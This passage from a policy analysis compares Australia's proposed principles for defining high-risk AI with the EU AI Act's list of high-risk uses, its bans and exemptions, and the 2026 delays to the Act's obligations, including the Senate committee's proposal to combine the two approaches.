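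The 2024 category covered models that were versatile, whereas the November plan covers companies whose models are advanced. The small model on a phone would no longer be covered unless a frontier company made it. The café would also be exempt, because the proposed duties fall on developers. An ordinary software firm would have no new duties for a CV scanner, although that was the department's clearest example of high-risk AI in 2024. An advanced model with a single specialised purpose, such as designing proteins, might be covered, whereas under the 2024 proposal it would have been assessed only against the six principles.

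Applying duties to selected companies also fits the June breach better. OpenAI's model was a prototype, and in the department's summary, none of the ten guardrails required developers to report incidents to the government. Husic had also left open whether the guardrails would bind overseas companies. The new duties would apply to frontier companies operating in Australia, so they could cover a model that such a company is training elsewhere and has never offered to Australians.

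But "most advanced" is a relative term. A model can fall behind the frontier without becoming any safer, simply because its rivals improve, and a company that matches the best 2026 models in 2028 may never count as a frontier company. The government will also need to decide how to identify the most advanced models, whether by training compute, capability tests or expert advice. The department asked for views on much the same choice in question 7, and the government has not announced a decision.

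## Principles or a list: comparison with the EU AI Act

The six principles leave each company to work out whether its use of AI is high-risk. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force a month before the proposals paper came out, lists the high-risk uses. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources preferred principles but asked whether Australia should have a list as well. It compared the two methods only briefly, and some of its summaries of the Act were wrong in ways that affect the choice.

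### How the EU classifies uses

Article 5 of the Act bans some uses outright. Companies may not use AI to manipulate people, or to exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. They may not build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet or CCTV, or infer the emotions of workers and students except for medical or safety reasons. The article also bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, predicting crimes solely from someone's profile or personality, and using biometric data to infer traits such as race or sexual orientation. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few serious purposes, such as finding a missing person.

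AI that isn't banned can be high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). One, under Article 6(1), concerns products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. AI is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

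Article 6(2) of the EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if their use is listed in Annex III. The list covers particular uses within eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential services and benefits; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. In education, for example, it includes AI that decides university admissions or monitors exams for cheating, but not AI that orders textbooks. The list is exhaustive, so Article 6(2) doesn't apply to unlisted uses, however harmful they are.

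Article 6(3) lets a provider, which is roughly what the Australian paper calls a developer, exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk. The system must do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, check past decisions for unusual patterns without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The European Commission gives the example of software that sorts school applications by the level applied for. If the software also ranked the applicants, it would lose the exemption. A system can never be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

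Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses to Annex III only if they fall within the eight areas and are at least as risky to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already there. The article lists eleven criteria for judging this, including how many people a system could harm, whether it would disproportionately affect one group, whether people can realistically opt out, how reversible the outcome is, and how large the benefits are. The department suggested several of the same considerations when it explained principles (c) and (f), and HTI wanted benefits to be considered too.

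### Errors in the department's summaries

The department described AI products in safety systems as "always" high-risk under EU law, but Article 6(1) applies only to products under the listed safety laws, and only when an outside body has to assess them. If a manufacturer can certify a toy itself, AI in the toy isn't high-risk by this route, even if it performs a safety function.

The department also wrote that the EU Act always treats AI as high-risk if it profiles individuals, and called this a catch-all for social scoring. In the final text, the rule applies only to systems that Annex III already covers. A streaming service profiles viewers when it works out which films they like, but Annex III doesn't list film recommendations. If Australia had copied the rule as the department described it, a large share of online advertising and shopping would have become high-risk. The Act deals with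 social scoring mostly through the Article 5 ban. The department cited the text that the European Parliament approved in March 2024, four months before the EU published the final version.

The department's main table of high-risk uses in other countries omits migration and border control. Attachment D, near the end of the paper, includes them, with examples such as examining visa applications and assessing whether a traveller is a security risk. The main table also omits content moderation, which was in Canada's draft law, and the department didn't explain either omission. It asked whether the uses in the main table were "equally applicable to Australia", so nothing would have prompted someone who read only that far to consider visas. The principles would still have covered many visa systems, mainly through (a) and (c).

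### Where each definition reaches further

The department described its principles as similar to those adopted in the EU. The closest matches are spread across several parts of the Act.

| Australian principle | Nearest EU counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Human rights | Fundamental rights criteria in Article 7 | An EU company can't decide that an interference is justified and so remove a listed use |
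| (b) Health and safety | Article 6(1); critical infrastructure in Annex III | Australia didn't require a product law or an outside assessment |
| (c) Legal and similar effects | Most of Annex III, including jobs, credit, benefits and visas | Australia also covered decisions outside the eight areas |
| (d) Groups | Article 5 ban on exploiting vulnerabilities; Article 7 criterion on effects on groups | The EU has no category for collective cultural rights |
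| (e) Economy, society, environment, rule of law | Courts, elections and infrastructure in Annex III | The EU has no category for the environment or the wider economy |
| (f) Severity and extent | Article 7 criteria; Article 6(3) exemptions | In the EU, severity mostly matters when officials write the list |

Principles (d) and (e) go furthest beyond the EU list. An image generator that imitates First Nations art could be high-risk under (d), but no area in Annex III deals with harm to a community's culture. Annex III also has no area that covers a bank's trading software, which might be high-risk under (e) if a failure could harm the economy.

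The Australian principles also cover uses that a developer can foresee but doesn't intend. The Act's list depends on the provider's intended purpose, which the European Commission distinguishes from foreseeable misuse. Suppose a company sells voice-cloning software only to podcasters. The software isn't a high-risk election tool in the EU merely because someone could use it to fake a call from a politician. Under the draft guidelines, though, a provider that markets a system for almost any purpose without consistently ruling out high-risk uses is treated as intending those uses too. Ruling them out in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise.

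The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, including social scoring. The department proposed no bans and only asked whether it should. Under its proposal, a company could have run a social scoring system if it complied with the ten guardrails and other laws. Testing and human oversight might make such a system more accurate, but they wouldn't address the objection to scoring people at all.

HTI proposed that a minister be able to declare a system or technology high-risk or prohibited if it restricted human rights without justification. This would be quicker than passing a new law for each ban, but companies would have less warning, and a minister might be reluctant to ban something the government was using. The Senate committee on adopting AI heard about the EU's bans from the Law Council and was concerned about social scoring and facial recognition databases, but it did not propose a ban in any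 of the three recommendations in its chapter on regulation.

### Three test cases

HTI used two hypothetical tools to argue against relying only on a list. One manages how hospital staff use stationery and does not affect patients' treatment. HTI warned that a list covering all AI in healthcare would classify this tool as high-risk and burden the hospital unnecessarily.

The EU's list wouldn't do this, because it has no general healthcare category. It covers narrower health uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, triaging emergency patients and pricing health insurance, while medical devices come under Article 6(1). A tool for ordering stationery does none of these things. It could become high-risk if the hospital wanted it to monitor and evaluate individual employees, which is a listed employment use and more serious than ordering stationery.

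HTI's other example is the supermarket system that matches customers' faces to their social media profiles. HTI worried that a list might miss it because supermarkets seem low-risk. Annex III doesn't mention supermarkets, but it does include remote biometric identification, which identifies people from a distance without their active involvement. That category isn't limited to the police, so it covers the supermarket's system. If somebody built the system's database by scraping faces indiscriminately from social media, Article 5 would ban the system.

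Read closely, the EU list therefore classifies both tools correctly. HTI's examples show a problem with listing sectors, but the EU lists uses within sectors, though the department's main table described some of these uses so loosely that they looked more like sectors.

The department mentioned automated environmental approvals under principle (e), but these are harder to classify as high-risk under the EU Act. For example, software that decides whether a company may clear a forest for a mine doesn't seem to fit any use in Annex III, such as deciding on welfare benefits, assisting a court or running the water supply. Protecting the environment is among the Act's stated aims, but the Commission can add uses only within the annex's eight areas, so adding such approvals would need legislation to create a new area.

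Under the Australian principles, the mine software would probably be high-risk. The damage could be severe and permanent, and principle (d) would apply as well as (e) if the forest mattered to a First Nations community. Software that only checked whether the application form was complete would probably not be high-risk. HTI's approach would also cover the mine software, because HTI wanted to add government administrative decisions to the contexts that suggest high risk.

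### Flexibility against certainty

The department preferred principles because a list can include harmless uses by accident and can become outdated when the technology changes suddenly. The EU has dealt with the first problem fairly well through narrow entries and the exemptions in Article 6(3), and the department thought Australia might need similar exemptions if it adopted a list. The second problem is more serious. The environmental example shows that a list can miss a use that people already know about, so it will presumably miss some that nobody has thought of yet.

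A list is easier to enforce than a set of principles. An EU regulator mainly has to show that a system's intended purpose matches a listed use. An Australian regulator would have had to show that a company had weighed six principles badly, even though the department had set no threshold for high risk.

The EU also avoids a problem with principle (f), under which an employer might argue that its CV scanner wasn't high-risk because a recruiter checked every rejection. The European Commission wrote that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system's purpose is on the list. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so a provider can't use it to avoid those duties. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory enough for an exemption.

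The draft guidelines also help answer the financial markets association's question about software that prepares data for a credit decision. Such software can be exempt if it is genuinely separate and doesn't materially influence the result. But if several components together influence a decision about a person, the provider has to assess them as one system, so it can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts.

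HTI doubted that a list would provide as much certainty as promised. It expected fierce arguments about the edges of each category, and thought companies might make false claims about where their systems would be used. The draft guidelines support the first point, since the Commission took more than 140 pages to explain Annex III, and some of the distinctions are narrow. For example, an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering isn't acting on behalf of the police, so its system isn't high-risk under the law enforcement heading. The system could be high-risk if the police outsourced the same work to the firm, though the effect on a wrongly flagged customer might be much the same.

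Even so, the firm can look up the answer in the list. Under the principles, the firm itself would have to weigh the consequences for the customer, and another firm with the same software might reach a different conclusion.

### Who decides, and when

Both approaches use principles, but different people apply them at different times. In the EU, legislators and the Commission weigh how severe, widespread and reversible the harm is when they write or amend the list. A provider then checks whether its product is on the list. Under Australia's proposal, each company would have weighed these factors itself for every product.

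The choice therefore depends partly on whose judgement to trust. A company knows its product better than an official, but saves money if it decides the risk is low. The Commission has no such financial interest and makes its changes publicly, though slowly. It reviews the list once a year, and until it acts, a dangerous new use within one of the eight areas can stay outside the high-risk rules. The Australian principles would have applied to that use from the first day, provided the company recognised the danger.

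The EU AI Act still relies partly on self-assessment. Providers decide whether their system falls under a listed use and whether it qualifies for an exemption. The Act as passed in 2024 required them to document a claimed exemption and register the system, which gives regulators a record to check. The Australian paper had no equivalent requirement for companies that decided they were outside the definition. This gap seems more important than the choice between principles and a list, and Australia could have closed it with either approach.

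Under the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A hospital might do this by using a general chatbot for triage. The department mentioned two other ways a deployer can take on these duties, substantial modification and rebranding, but not a change of purpose. Including it would have been useful for Australia's unsettled question of when a deployer becomes a developer.

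### The Senate committee's compromise

In November 2024 the Senate committee recommended defining high-risk AI by principles plus a non-exhaustive list of uses. It reasoned that a list alone might be too prescriptive and omit dangerous uses, while principles alone might create uncertainty. The Parliament of Australia report said that submitters "ranging from the Law Council of Australia to the Tech Council of Australia", an industry body, supported combining the two.

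Other views were more mixed. HTI wanted high-risk contexts to be one factor among several, and the Law Society of New South Wales wanted examples under each principle. The information industry association had its own list, while the financial markets association preferred to leave the judgement to companies. The two dissenting Coalition senators thought robust principles would make a list redundant. With such principles, a list would not cover any more systems, but it would still save companies from having to argue about obvious cases.

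The committee's compromise would have given companies less certainty than the EU Act does. A company whose system was on the list would know it was covered, but any other company would still have to apply the principles to find out. In the EU, a company whose system isn't in Annex III and isn't part of a regulated product can usually conclude that it isn't high-risk. For most businesses, whose AI is fairly harmless, being able to rule that out is probably more useful than knowing for certain that a listed system is covered.

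The committee also left the list's legal effect unclear. In its discussion, it called the entries "examples", which might leave room to argue that a listed use was not high-risk in a particular case. But its recommendation was for "explicitly defined" high-risk uses, which seems to rule out that argument. If it did, Australia would have needed an exemption for harmless uses, like Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act. The government neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation when it responded in 2026.

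The committee's option still seems the best available, because the principles would cover gaps like the environmental one and the list would settle the common cases. It would work better with narrow list entries, as in Annex III, and a duty to record any decision that a system fell outside the definition.

### The EU rules in late 2026

The EU list hasn't been tested in practice because the duties for high-risk AI don't apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates to 8 July 2026. The duties for Annex III uses will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

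One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow these standards are legally presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reported that the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards for high-risk AI in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

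The Act's scope has also changed slightly. According to the European Parliament's summary, the definition of "safety component" is now narrower and leaves out AI that is unlikely to have a negative impact. That takes the law further from the department's claim that safety-related AI is always high-risk. The original bans have applied since February 2025, and new ones took effect on 2 December 2026. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the new bans cover sexual deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

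The European Commission's guidance is late too. The Act required it by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May, and took comments until 23 July. The compliance software company Secure Privacy reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

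Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only gained time. Raposo objected that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and a later start date doesn't reduce those requirements. The delay does give companies longer to find out whether they are on the list, although many will be relying on draft guidance until the Commission finishes it.
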